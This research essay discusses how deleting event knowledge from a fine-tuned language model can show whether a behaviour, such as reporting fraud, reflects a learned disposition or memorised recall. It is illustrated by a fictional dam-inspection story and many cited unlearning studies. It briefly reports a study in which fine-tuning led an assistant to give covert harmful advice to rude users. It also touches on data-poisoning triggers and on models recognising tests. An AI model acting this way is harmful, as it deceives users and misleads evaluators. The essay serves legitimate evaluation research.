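# Testing whether a fine-tuned language model has learned a disposition or is replaying what it memorised, by deleting the knowledge

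## What a fine-tuned model may have learned, and what deletion can test

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on a smaller set of texts that someone has picked for a purpose. These might be support conversations, medical notes, or stories about people who behave well. The training rule favours better prediction of these texts but does not specify what else the model should learn from them.

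A model fine-tuned on accounts of an event may reproduce sentences from the accounts, or answer questions about the event in words that none of them used. It may also start to act as the people in the accounts did, even in situations unrelated to the event. This last change could mean that the model has acquired a general way of acting, or that it is replaying what it memorised. One test is to delete the knowledge of the event from the fine-tuned model, check that it is gone, and see whether the behaviour remains.

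### The dam inspections

Suppose a developer invents a story about Ruth Calder, an engineer at the firm that inspects the Vellan dam. Calder finds that her firm has been copying old water-pressure readings into new safety reports. She sends the true readings to the regulator, which orders the reservoir lowered. The developer writes a few hundred accounts of these events (news reports, letters, interviews and testimony) and fine-tunes a model on them. Because Calder and the dam are fictional, the model cannot have learned about them earlier in its training. The developer then tests the model in other scenarios, such as one where a clinic bills for operations that never took place and another where a food plant alters its temperature logs. The model reported the wrongdoing in 20% of these scenarios before fine-tuning and reports it in 80% afterwards.

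The numbers are made up, but the effect is plausible. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is insulted and then begins to slip harmful advice into friendly answers. Another model then played the user in ordinary conversations with the fine-tuned assistant, in twelve scenarios absent from the stories. The assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none of those in which the user stayed polite. A version fine-tuned only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. So a hundred stories about people were enough to change how an assistant behaves in another format and on other subjects. We can't tell from these rates whether the assistant draws on anything it retains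 about those particular stories when a user insults it.

### Text, knowledge and disposition

Memorised text is hard to identify because a model can complete a sentence from the accounts word for word without having stored it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model that can add will correctly answer a sum that was never in its training data. They therefore separate generalisation, which is information about the process that produces texts of a certain kind, from unintended memorisation, which is information about one specific dataset. They measure unintended memorisation in bits, as roughly how much shorter the encoding of a text becomes when the trained model is used alongside a reference model that captures only texts of that kind in general.

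Correcting for how common a continuation is can greatly reduce the number of sequences counted as memorised. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) compares the probability of a continuation after its own opening with its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. In the largest models tested from two families, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the usual criterion counts as memorised were statistically common. Completing "Calder sent the readings to" with "the regulator" is very weak evidence of memorisation, because most people who had never heard of Calder would guess the same.

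Event knowledge is what a model can state or infer about a particular event: who, what, when, why and with what result. It does not depend on any one wording. A model may hold a fact and still be largely unable to use it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts that were new to them. The models recalled 97% to nearly 100% of the facts when asked directly, but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required chaining two facts together. The researchers then copied the model's internal representation of the question's starting entity from one layer to another. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on the chained questions rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The models had stored the facts but had not used them in their ordinary computation, so a wrong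 answer about the dam is weak evidence that the knowledge is missing.

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones unlike the training examples. Philosophers use the word similarly. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, the view that to believe or desire something is to have suitable dispositions across a variety of actual and possible circumstances. A fine-tuned model may instead have learned surface mimicry, in which it matches the training examples by reproducing their content or style and fails where they give no guide. *Story Imprinting* gives the example of a set of stories in which every character begins each utterance with "YEAH". A model could pick up this habit by superficial pattern-matching, without learning an abstract trait.

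Reading the accounts will not reliably show which of these the model has learned from them. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some other area, and asked machine-learning researchers to predict the change from the data. On 64 datasets, the researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing gives 50%, and a frontier language model was right in 86%. Ye and colleagues had searched for data with surprising effects, so the effects of everyday data may well be easier to predict.

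The dam case is also hard because knowledge of the event can itself produce the behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that the prompt doesn't have to supply such a cue. After training on documents about a character, fine-tuning on one of the character's behaviours can bring out another. A model might therefore report the clinic because stored facts about Ruth Calder steer it, even in a scenario that mentions neither her nor any dam. This would look just like a tendency that no longer depends on those facts.

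### Counterfactual memorisation

There is an exact definition of memorisation that deals with the lucky guess. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a training example x as

mem(x) = E[ M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S ] − E[ M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S ]

S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model that results from training on S, and M is a score for how well that model does on x. The first term is the expected score when x is in S, and the second is the expected score when it is not. Zhang and colleagues used the share of correctly predicted tokens as the score. They trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the data, and for every document compared the models trained with it and those trained without it. If models trained with one of the letters about the dam predict 90% of its tokens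 on average, and models trained without it predict 40%, the difference for that letter is 0.5.

A high score shows that training on the letter improved the model's performance on that letter. It does not identify a disposition, which would show in other cases, such as what the model does about the clinic's bills. Zhang and colleagues also define counterfactual influence, which is the same difference measured on another example; memorisation is the influence of an example on itself. If we take all the accounts together and use the reporting rate as the score, their influence is roughly the 60-point difference already found in the dam case (80% minus 20%). That is good evidence that the accounts caused the rise. But a model that relies on what it retains about Calder and a model that has become readier to report would both produce those 60 points.

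Repeated text can also lower the memorisation score. In a corpus of news articles, Zhang and colleagues found about 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, and among these the score fell as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). When one copy is left out, the model still learns the same thing from the others. If there are a few hundred accounts of one event, each could score close to zero even though the model has learned the whole story, so anyone applying the definition here has to leave the accounts out as a group. Their models were also small, at about 112 million parameters, and the strong influence they found could usually be explained by overlapping text. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models would show strong influence between documents that share meaning but no wording, which is the kind of influence at issue in the dam case.

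### Derived capabilities, and what to delete

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a conference paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", defines a derived capability as behavioural competence that one can plausibly attribute to training on a given set of examples, and that generalises beyond those exact examples. In one case, a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning generated by another company's model, and must later remove its influence. The model may then fail on every question in that dataset but keep a general skill at mathematics that it gained from the data. Another case is data poisoning, where an attacker plants examples to induce some behaviour, such as a response to a hidden trigger, and does not care whether the model can recite them. The definition covers habits and triggered behaviours, so the 60 points would fall under it, although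 "competence" is an odd word for a readiness to report fraud.

Their argument implies that an experimenter could learn nothing from a successful deletion. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for procedures that produce a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set (the examples marked for removal). If the forget set consists of all the accounts of the dam and such a procedure succeeds, the model must lose every derived capability that it owed to those accounts. Reporting then goes back to 20% whether the fine-tuned model had learned a disposition or was replaying what it had memorised.

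The deletion should therefore remove the event knowledge but leave whatever else the accounts instilled, as an ablation removes one part of a system to see what stops working. The two may not be cleanly separable inside a network. Yoon and colleagues would classify most attempts of this kind as suppression or editing. In the looser and more common usage, unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned specified material, which can be knowledge as well as a list of texts. A deletion is then any attempt to remove knowledge by unlearning, successful or not. It is suppression if it only stops the model from expressing knowledge that remains recoverable. Residual recall is event knowledge that still influences the model after a deletion, whether or not any probe (a single test for remaining knowledge) detects it.

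### The four outcomes

Two things can vary once the deletion is done: whether the event knowledge has all gone, and whether the model still reports wrongdoing.

| | Reporting stays near 80% | Reporting falls to about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal complete** | The behaviour does not need the event knowledge. This is evidence for a disposition. | The behaviour needed the event knowledge, or went out along with it, provided that the deletion did no general damage. |
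| **Removal incomplete** | No conclusion. Residual recall may be producing the behaviour. | At most, the knowledge that remains is not enough for the behaviour, again provided that there was no general damage. |

Survival is informative only in the top row, and experimenters can easily be wrong about being in it. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) applied two unlearning methods to three models and measured forgetting both on the forget set and on new texts that are some distance from it but that a model learns to expect from it. The two measurements clearly disagreed in 61.1% of the scenarios, mostly with less forgetting on the new texts. For example, a model can appear to have forgotten a novel by the usual measures but retain the fan fiction based on it. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) also cautions that a low rate of direct recovery implies neither deletion nor intact storage,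 so a model that no longer names Calder could be in either row.

Even if the knowledge is completely removed, behaviour that survives shows only that it doesn't depend on knowledge of the events. A model could lose every fact about the dam but keep stock phrases about duty and regulators, which would be enough to produce the behaviour in any scenario that resembles the accounts closely enough. Ruling out this surface mimicry requires testing the model in scenarios where the accounts offer no guidance.

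If reporting disappears after the deletion, a different check is needed, because the procedure may have damaged the model generally. A model that can no longer follow a two-page scenario will fail to report the false bills for reasons unrelated to Ruth Calder. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning works faster on data that resemble the model's training distribution but severely compromises the model's usefulness, and the dam accounts would seem to be data of that kind. A control deletion, which applies the same procedure at the same strength to an unrelated event, measures such damage. If reporting stays at 80% after the control and drops to 20% after the real deletion, general damage is a poor explanation. But the disposition may have sat so close to the event knowledge in the network that the deletion removed both. The control cannot exclude this,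 so disappearance is the harder result to interpret.

The table's distinctions are also too sharp. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, says there is no clear line between memorisation and generalisation, and treats memorisation as learning with only a little generalisation. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) cites research suggesting that memorisation may be a prerequisite for generalising well. A doctor may be careful with a drug because she remembers one patient, but her care is still a disposition because she shows it with every new patient. If she forgot that patient, as in the deletion test, she might remain somewhat careful. Similarly, the model might report 50% of the time after the deletion. The simplest interpretation is that half of the rise depended on the event knowledge and half did not, but a damaged model that chose at random between reporting and keeping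 quiet would also report 50% of the time.

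## Testing the behaviour before anything is deleted

Deletion takes work, can damage the model, and often gives a result that is hard to interpret. Several easier tests change only the model's input. They can expose the cruder kinds of replay, and if they do, deletion may be unnecessary. In the dam case, the tests start from a model that reports wrongdoing in 80% of scenarios, up from 20% before fine-tuning.

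### New scenarios

The clinic and food plant cases closely resemble the accounts. In both, as in the Vellan dam story, an organisation falsifies a record and an outside authority would want to know. A model that had only learned to continue such stories with a letter to the regulator would do well on both.

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), a paper on using language models in place of human subjects, compares a model to an economics student preparing for a game theory exam. A student who has only memorised the material shallowly does badly when a game has different payoffs or allows different actions. For the dam model, the equivalent is a scenario where the wrongdoing leaves no record (a supervisor bullies trainees into unpaid work), or where there is no regulator and the honest act is to refuse to sign. The experimenter should also run the original model, before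 fine-tuning, on the same scenarios, because its rate of honest action may not be 20% in all of them.

If the 60-point rise persists in these scenarios, the model isn't just repeating sentences or a stock plot, though it may still be using stored facts about Ruth Calder. If the rise shrinks as the scenarios get further from the accounts, the model could be mimicking the accounts' surface features, or it could have a narrow disposition, like a person who is scrupulous about paperwork but careless about everything else.

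### Changed names and dates

Another test keeps the plot but changes the engineer, dam, country and year. The experimenter puts the model in Calder's position with the original details and then with the new ones. If the model reports in 95% of runs with the original details and in 30% with the new ones, the original details were triggering the behaviour. An unchanged rate doesn't show that the model is recalling nothing, because it could still be recalling the plot.

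Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to rely on hidden names in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, where language models played the governments of the powers just before the First World War, among other conflicts. A model that recognised 1914 might repeat what happened then, so they hid the countries' names and altered minor facts. A world war still broke out in every run. With GPT-4, the alliances scored about 78 out of 100 for agreement with the historical ones, averaged over seven runs.

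Hua and colleagues then restored the real names and told the models to replicate history. The alliance score rose to 97 for all three models, including GPT-3.5, which had scored only 43 with hidden names. The models had therefore learned the alliances but did not fully reproduce them when the names were hidden. It is unclear how much of the rise was due to the names, because Hua and colleagues also changed the instructions and the round at which they scored the simulation.

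In the runs with real names, the models also scored below 20 on declarations of war, because they declared almost all the wars of the whole conflict instead of those that began it. Recall can produce mistakes like this. If the dam model responds to the clinic's false bills by asking for the reservoir to be lowered, that is a sign of recall that the reporting rate could not show.

More recent evidence gives less reason to trust that disguising a text will stop a model from recognising it. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, removed names, places, dates and numbers from the opening statements of company earnings calls and asked GPT-4o to identify the company. It named the right company for every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for more than 85% of the calls by each of the seven largest technology firms they tested. For Apple, it also gave the correct quarter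 and year 93.2% of the time. One transcript from the furniture company Ethan Allen retained little except generic talk of backlogs and margins, but GPT-4o still named the company, the quarter and the year.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that if the model identifies the source, the disguise has failed, but a model that can't identify it may still be using its knowledge of the source in some other way. They also require the model to perform above a baseline on the disguised text, because a poor result might otherwise mean only that the disguise removed something the task needed.

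The story of an engineer who finds old water-pressure readings copied into new safety reports is recognisable whatever names it uses. If the experimenter changes enough to make the dam story unrecognisable, the result is another new scenario. Changing only the names is therefore most useful when the behaviour disappears, since this shows that it depended on the names.

### Facts that reverse the right action

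A harder test keeps the story looking the same but changes a fact so that the memorised action is now wrong. Suppose the engineer again finds identical pressure readings in two successive reports. This time, a maintenance log shows that a technician took new readings for the second report and happened to get the same values, while the supposedly true readings come from a broken gauge. Sending those to the regulator would needlessly lower the reservoir and cut off a town's water. A model that is replaying the story will send them anyway, whereas one that responds to evidence of wrongdoing should open the log and not contact the regulator.

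In *TwinLab-Bench*, Wan and Zhu (2026) made a change of this kind to simulated laboratories. The benchmark's 52 tasks are built from the records of real laboratories. An AI agent receives the notes, data and provisional conclusions from some point in a laboratory's work, and designs experiments to find out what is happening. A second AI system returns results drawn from the laboratory's records and from programs fitted to its data. Since the records are public, the agent might already have learned the answer in training.

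Wan and Zhu tested for this by changing the true state of the laboratory while keeping the task description and the files word for word. They replaced the original cause of the problem with another cause documented in the scientific literature for the same kind of problem. An agent relying on its memory of the source would give the original cause. They did this in 11 cases and excluded one because the agent never ran an experiment that involved the changed part. In 8 of the remaining 10, the agent's conclusion followed the new state. In one it followed the new state only in direction, and in another it was consistent with the new state but the agent had not verified it. The agent did not mention the original study in any run.

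This is a good design, but the result is weak evidence about an event that a model has memorised well. With 10 cases, a standard 95% interval for the true share runs from about 44% to 97%. There was also hardly any memorised material that could conflict with the evidence. When Wan and Zhu questioned Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without tools or files, it recalled the source's conclusion for none of the 52 tasks. The dam model, by contrast, has trained on several hundred accounts of a single event.

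The benchmark required the agent to find the decisive evidence itself. In 33 tasks, the files did not contain that evidence, and two models that could not run experiments passed none of those tasks. This requirement is worth copying in the dam scenario, where the maintenance log can go in a file that the model has to open. The experimenter can then distinguish runs in which the model read the log and reported anyway from runs in which it never opened the file.

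A model that reports the engineer's firm in the reversed scenario could be replaying the dam story, or it could be reporting indiscriminately. A reversed clinic scenario helps distinguish the two. For example, the operations missing from the clinic's own records might have taken place at a partner hospital, so the bills are correct. If the model wrongly reports the firm but not the clinic, its memory of the dam is the likely cause. If it wrongly reports both, it has probably learned to report anything that looks irregular.

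A model could respond perfectly to the evidence in all four versions and still depend on its knowledge of the event. In the accounts, Calder reported because the readings were false. A model that used its stored facts about her to work out what she would do would therefore also keep quiet once the log had cleared the firm.

In WarAgent, Hua and colleagues tried reversing the facts in the model instead of in the scenario. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 108 examples describing a world in which Austria-Hungary did not declare war after the assassination of the archduke and the First World War never happened. They reasoned that if the simulation relied on remembered history, it should now end in peace at least sometimes. They ran it seven times, and it still ended in world war. They took this as a sign that the simulation may not depend on memorised history.

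Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning weakened GPT-3.5's reasoning. Its alliance score fell from 43 to 31 and its mobilisation score from 78 to 62. Even before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's simulated wars made little sense, with Britain declaring war on both France and Russia. The 108 fine-tuning examples also used real names, which the simulation hid, so the model may never have used the new facts. A deletion can fail in the same ways, by damaging the model or by missing the knowledge that the behaviour depends on.

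### Recognising the source or the purpose

The experimenter can also ask the model whether a scenario resembles a known event and what the scenario is testing. These questions belong in a separate session, because they could prompt the model to recall the dam and change its behaviour. Wan and Zhu asked for the source of each task in one session and for the most likely answer in another.

Comparing a model's behaviour on tasks whose source it does and does not recognise is more useful than the recognition rate alone. Opus 5.5 scored 43.3 on the 9 tasks whose source it named and 43.2 on the 22 whose source it did not. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model on the benchmark, scored 49.0 on the 16 tasks whose source it named and 58.7 on the other 15. If memory of the sources had raised the scores, we would expect higher scores on the recognised tasks. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*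 (2025) takes a related approach in finance, using a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent predictive power is tied to memorisation.

For the dam model, the experimenter would sort the scenarios by whether the model mentions Calder or the dam when asked, then compare the reporting rates in the two groups. Rates of 82% where it does and 79% where it doesn't would suggest that recognition matters little. Rates of 95% and 40% would raise the suspicion that the model is replaying what it memorised. But a narrow disposition would produce the same gap, because the scenarios the model recognises are probably also those most like the accounts.

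A separate problem is that a model may report the clinic because it recognises that someone is testing its honesty. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 studies that simulate social behaviour with language models. When asked to infer each study's aim from its instructions, six recent models were right in 65.2% of cases, and in about 84% for the group of studies made up mostly of classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In an earlier pilot on 39 papers, older models were right in 50.8% of cases. The audit attributes the increase to more capable models, though differences between the two sets of studies may account for some of it.

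A story about forged temperature logs is probably about as obvious a test as a classic game. That alone can't explain the 60-point rise, because the model faced the same scenarios before fine-tuning and reported in only 20% of them. But the accounts may have taught the model what a tester would like to see. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 experiment with human subjects in which the effect appeared only among those who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Similarly, if the dam model reports much more often in scenarios whose purpose it can state, the rise may be a response to being tested. However, a model that can state the purpose when asked may not have considered it when it acted.

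### Knowing a fact and using it

The dam model's behaviour at the clinic may not depend on what it has learned about Ruth Calder, even though it would presumably do very well in a quiz about her. Dai and colleagues, whose models recalled nearly all their new facts but seldom chained two of them together, offer a reason why a model can recall a fact without using it in its reasoning. These models process text in a sequence of layers. On their account, fine-tuning first stores a fact in early or late layers, which is enough for answering a direct question, but reasoning in several steps happens in the middle layers, which the fact may never reach.

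Dai and colleagues tested this by copying internal representations between every pair of layers, and they repeated the scan as training went on. Before the model had memorised the facts, copying rarely helped. Once it had, copying between some pairs of layers let the model answer a chained question that it still got wrong unaided. With more training, copying worked between more pairs, and in successful cases the model eventually answered correctly without it. In the other cases, progress stopped before that point. They argue that this happens because a model that already answers the training questions correctly makes almost no error on them, which leaves little to drive further change.

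Disturbing the model at random does not account for most of the gain. In the smallest Qwen model tested, accuracy on chained questions rose from 7.8% to 44% with the best copy of the right representation, but only to 15% with a representation from an unrelated fact. Writing out the reasoning first also helped, raising the largest Qwen model's accuracy from 12.4% to 39%. The dam model might therefore use its knowledge of Calder more when it reasons at length than when it answers immediately.

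Accuracy also depended on the kind of question. When a question named two entities and asked what they had in common, the models were right 77% to 98% of the time. The clinic scenario is more like a chained question, because it names neither Calder nor the dam, and the model would have to connect the bills to her case and her case to what she did. So a model could plausibly know everything about the dam and use none of it at the clinic. However, this evidence comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that learned isolated facts as questions and answers. Training on hundreds of differently worded accounts may well produce knowledge that is easier to use.

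Lopez-Lira and colleagues' data on a larger model follow a similar pattern. They asked GPT-4o to forecast the S&P 500 share index on dates within its training period. With no other information, it got the direction of the daily change right 74% of the time, far better than on dates after its training data ended. When they supplied the closing values of the previous two days, its accuracy fell to 49%, about chance. GPT-4o seems to have used the supplied figures instead of its memory.

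### What outputs alone can show

These tests all judge the model by its outputs, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that outputs cannot separate forecasting from recall. Suppose we want to know how well a model would have forecast the economy in 2010, but its training data run to 2023. Let θ be the parameters that result from training on all the data, and θₜ the parameters that the same procedure would have produced from data up to date t. D gives the answer that a model with those parameters scores highest for a question Q. Then

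wanted answer = D(θₜ, Q)

observed answer = D(θ, Q, P)

where P is any added instruction, such as one to use only data from before 2010.

The argument concerns questions where hindsight can change the answer. For example, a model that has read about the financial crisis of 2008 may classify a cheerful housing article from 2007 as negative, while a model trained only up to 2007 would have called it optimistic. Hindsight makes no difference to other tasks, such as extracting company names from an article.

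If the model's forecast is correct, it may have followed the instruction and forecast well, or remembered what happened. If the forecast is wrong, the model may have followed the instruction and forecast badly, or used its memory of what people believed in 2010 to imitate a forecaster of the time. Any observed answer is therefore compatible with any value of the wanted answer, and trying more instructions produces more answers with the same defect. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that the observed answers provide no information about the wanted one.

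They extend this to fine-tuning a model to forget. If its answers change afterwards, its parameters may have moved close to θₜ, or it may have learned to suppress knowledge it still contains. They conclude that, because the answers look the same in both cases, such fine-tuning does not help unless someone verifies what has changed inside the model.

In the dam case, acting from a disposition corresponds to forecasting, and acting on event knowledge corresponds to recall. The goal is to find out what the model would do at the clinic if it lacked the event knowledge but kept everything else the accounts taught it. This is harder to obtain than θₜ, which economists can approximate with models trained only on earlier text, because a model trained without the accounts would lack the disposition as well as the knowledge.

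The argument needs at least four premises:

1. The model has trained on the outcome.
2. Knowing the outcome can change its answer.
3. The researcher sees only its outputs.
4. The researcher has no further assumption or comparison that links these outputs to the wanted answer.

"Zero information" is true only under the last of these, and it is a poor guide to what we should believe. Lopez-Lira and colleagues themselves draw an inference from outputs when they treat implausibly high accuracy as a sign that instructions to ignore later events usually fail. Similarly, if the dam model reports the clinic, keeps quiet when the maintenance log clears the firm, and does equally well in scenarios that it doesn't connect with the dam, it is unlikely to be reciting a story. The only rival explanation left is that it works out what Calder would do. This predicts the same outputs as a disposition in every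 scenario, so adding scenarios won't separate them.

Deletion tries to undo the first premise by making the model behave as though it had never trained on the event. Outputs alone can't confirm that deletion has worked, so it adds evidence only if the third or fourth premise also fails. The third fails if the researcher can examine the model's internal activations, or retrain it briefly to see whether the knowledge returns. The fourth fails if there is a suitable comparison model, or a well-supported assumption about what the deletion procedure removes. The researcher can't simply drop the second premise, because the experiment is testing whether event knowledge changes what the model does.

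Looking inside the model does not settle the question completely. Lopez-Lira and colleagues note that any test of memorisation gives only a lower bound on what a model has stored, and this applies to internal tests too. If a search of the activations finds nothing about Calder, it is less likely that the model's reporting comes from what it stored about her. How much less likely depends on how reliably the same search finds knowledge the model is known to have.

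## Deciding which knowledge to delete

Before deleting anything, the experimenter has to list what the model should forget. For the dam model, the list must include every fact about Ruth Calder that could influence what the model does at the clinic, but leave out its readiness to report wrongdoing, although the model learned both from the same accounts.

### The forget-closure

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed using deletion to find out whether language models can discover anything. A model that proves a known theorem may have worked out the proof or remembered it. Yang would delete the theorem and ask the model to prove it again. Since the model could piece the theorem together from related material, Yang would delete its whole "forget-closure", which consists of:

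- direct statements of the result, including proofs and code
- paraphrases with the same meaning
- intermediate steps that entail the result
- chains of several facts from which a model could reconstruct it
- other formulations that give the same answer

The experimenter would then test whether any of the deleted knowledge remains, give the model only permitted axioms and tools, and verify its answer with a proof checker or hidden test cases. Yang's *Unlearning as Ablation* is a position paper that proposes this test but contains no experiments.

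In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on 20 classic algorithms and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They trained each model to answer conceptual questions about an algorithm without revealing it, then gave the model programming problems that require a method as efficient as that algorithm. There were nine algorithms that no model recovered without hints.

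Zhao and colleagues used a much smaller forget set than Yang's closure. It contained only conceptual questions, because training on the programming problems might have taught the models to refuse or fail them. They do not claim to have removed all the knowledge. Since any leftover knowledge would help the models, they treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to reinvent. But damage from the deletion would lower the rate. Gemma 4 12B's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2 to 68.0 after the deletions, and to 45.6 after the worst one, so some of the failures may be due to weaker reasoning.

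A model can perform worse without losing any stored fact. When Zhao and colleagues only blocked words from the algorithm's name in the output and left the parameters unchanged, recovery fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points across four models.

The dam test reverses Yang's criterion for success. Yang hopes the model will derive the deleted knowledge again, whereas the dam model should be unable to derive what Calder did, though it may still report wrongdoing elsewhere. The closure of an event is also easier to draw up than that of a theorem. A theorem follows from the axioms, so a closure containing everything that entails it would include the axioms, and someone has to decide where to stop. But general knowledge about dams, however extensive, doesn't imply that Ruth Calder wrote to the regulator; only other facts about the event do.

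### Facts from which others follow

A model may deny that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still affirm that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, use this example to show why deleting isolated facts is not enough. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) had already given an exact condition. Let K be the facts the model knows, U the facts that the deletion removes, and R a set of inference rules. The deletion of a fact k is deep if

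k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

where Ω is everything that the rules can derive from the remaining facts. If the model loses k itself but the rules can still derive it, the deletion is superficial. Deleting everything would meet the condition, so the best deletion also keeps as many other facts as possible.

Real facts often support each other without strictly implying each other, so Wei and colleagues replaced fixed rules with a judge. They took 200 facts that each of two models knew, from a database built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and deleted them with five methods in several variants. They then questioned the models about neighbouring facts and kept those that the models affirmed with enough confidence and that formed chains of at most three links from the deleted fact's subject to its object. OpenAI's o4-mini rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts supported the deleted one. The score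 for a deletion is the average of

(rating before − rating after) / rating before

A score of 1 means that nothing supports the deleted facts any more, and 0 means that the deletion had no effect.

For most deletions, this score was at least 20% lower than a score based on the deleted fact alone, and for more than half it was over 30% lower. One deletion scored 0.96 on the facts alone and 0.66 when neighbouring facts were included. In another case, a model became unsure whether the architects B+H had created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still affirmed that B+H was known for its link with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. From those two facts, the judge inferred that B+H had created it.

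The percentages make the problem look more uniform than it was. In more than half of the 40 combinations of model, method and format, the score on the facts alone was already below 0.2, so the deletion had hardly worked. A fall from 0.027 to 0.007 counts as a 74% reduction. Also, the judge combined the facts, which the models that Dai and colleagues studied often failed to do themselves. But a leftover fact about the Vellan dam could influence the dam model without any chain of inference, so the experimenter should delete the supporting facts whether or not the model can combine them.

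Deleting every supporting fact can have serious drawbacks. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) deleted 100 facts about Harry Potter characters from each of two larger models, using three forget sets. The first contained only the target facts, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. The second added every supporting fact the researchers had found. The third added only a "minimum cut", the set of supporting facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every known path to the target. A fact has more weight the more confident the model is of it. For example, the model can infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings from the fact that they have the same father, so forgetting that he is Ron's father is enough to break that path.

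The table shows the results for one of the five deletion methods. This method also trained the models on material they should keep. The forgetting score measures how much the deletion weakened the supporting paths, with 1 as the maximum. The other columns show the share of nearby questions on which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Forget set | Qwen3.5-27B: forgetting | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers kept | Gemma 4 31B: forgetting | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers kept |
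|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

The minimum cut is a good compromise for preventing anyone from inferring a particular fact. It suits the dam test less well because it deliberately leaves most of the surrounding facts in place. Removing the link between Calder and the report might still leave the model with the fact that the regulator lowered the Vellan reservoir after an honest engineer wrote in. The experimenter should therefore delete all the supporting facts. This is safer than deleting facts about the Weasley family, which support many others, because the model needs these invented details for nothing else.

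Asking the model what it knows will not produce a complete list. Wang and colleagues also decoded the model's middle layers and found names missing from its answers. With this step, they found at least one supporting path for 93% of targets on Gemma, up from 76%. For the dam model, the experimenter can start with the accounts, which contain every detail the developer invented, and then use the same kind of search to find associations the model formed on its own.

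### Deleting too much

The accounts also contain knowledge that should stay. A news report that explains why the copied readings were dangerous has to mention that rising water pressure can weaken a dam. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether deletion methods can remove what only one document contains while sparing what it shares with others.

Jeung and colleagues invented 120 professors, with 20 facts about each, and wrote five documents about them in different styles, such as an interview and a set of career timelines. All five documents covered the same 60 professors, and each also covered 12 professors of its own. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all five documents and then tried nine methods of deleting one of them. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on only the other four. An ideal deletion would match this copy, which knew the shared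 professors and almost nothing about the 12 unique to the deleted document.

Most methods stopped the model from reproducing the deleted document's wording but left many of the facts. Answers to questions about the 12 unique professors were scored out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers. The model scored 83.8 before deletion and between 24.3 and 55.1 after it, compared with 5.2 for the reference model. On the shared professors, the reference model scored 98.3, while the model scored between 33.5 and 74.0 after deletion with the nine methods. The method that removed the most unique knowledge cut the shared score to 50.7. Jeung and colleagues conclude that current methods have trouble separating the two kinds of knowledge. They stopped each deletion once knowledge unique to the other four documents had fallen below a fixed level, and the exact scores depend on that stopping point.

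This loss barely showed on general benchmarks. The average over six of them was 40.6 for the reference model and between 35.8 and 40.3 after deletion. So the dam model may have lost something it learned alongside the event even if it still does well at mathematics and general knowledge.

An experimenter can protect shared knowledge during the deletion by continuing to train the model on a retain set of texts or questions that cover the knowledge to be kept. But if the retain set includes scenarios in which the model reports wrongdoing, training on them teaches the behaviour again, and its survival is no longer evidence that the model had already learned a disposition. The retain set for the dam model should therefore contain facts and ordinary tasks but no demonstrations of reporting.

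### Untraining and unlearning

How far a deletion should spread beyond its forget set depends on its aim. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers use one word for two different aims. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, and A(D) the model that results from training on D. Untraining aims at the model

A(D ∖ S)

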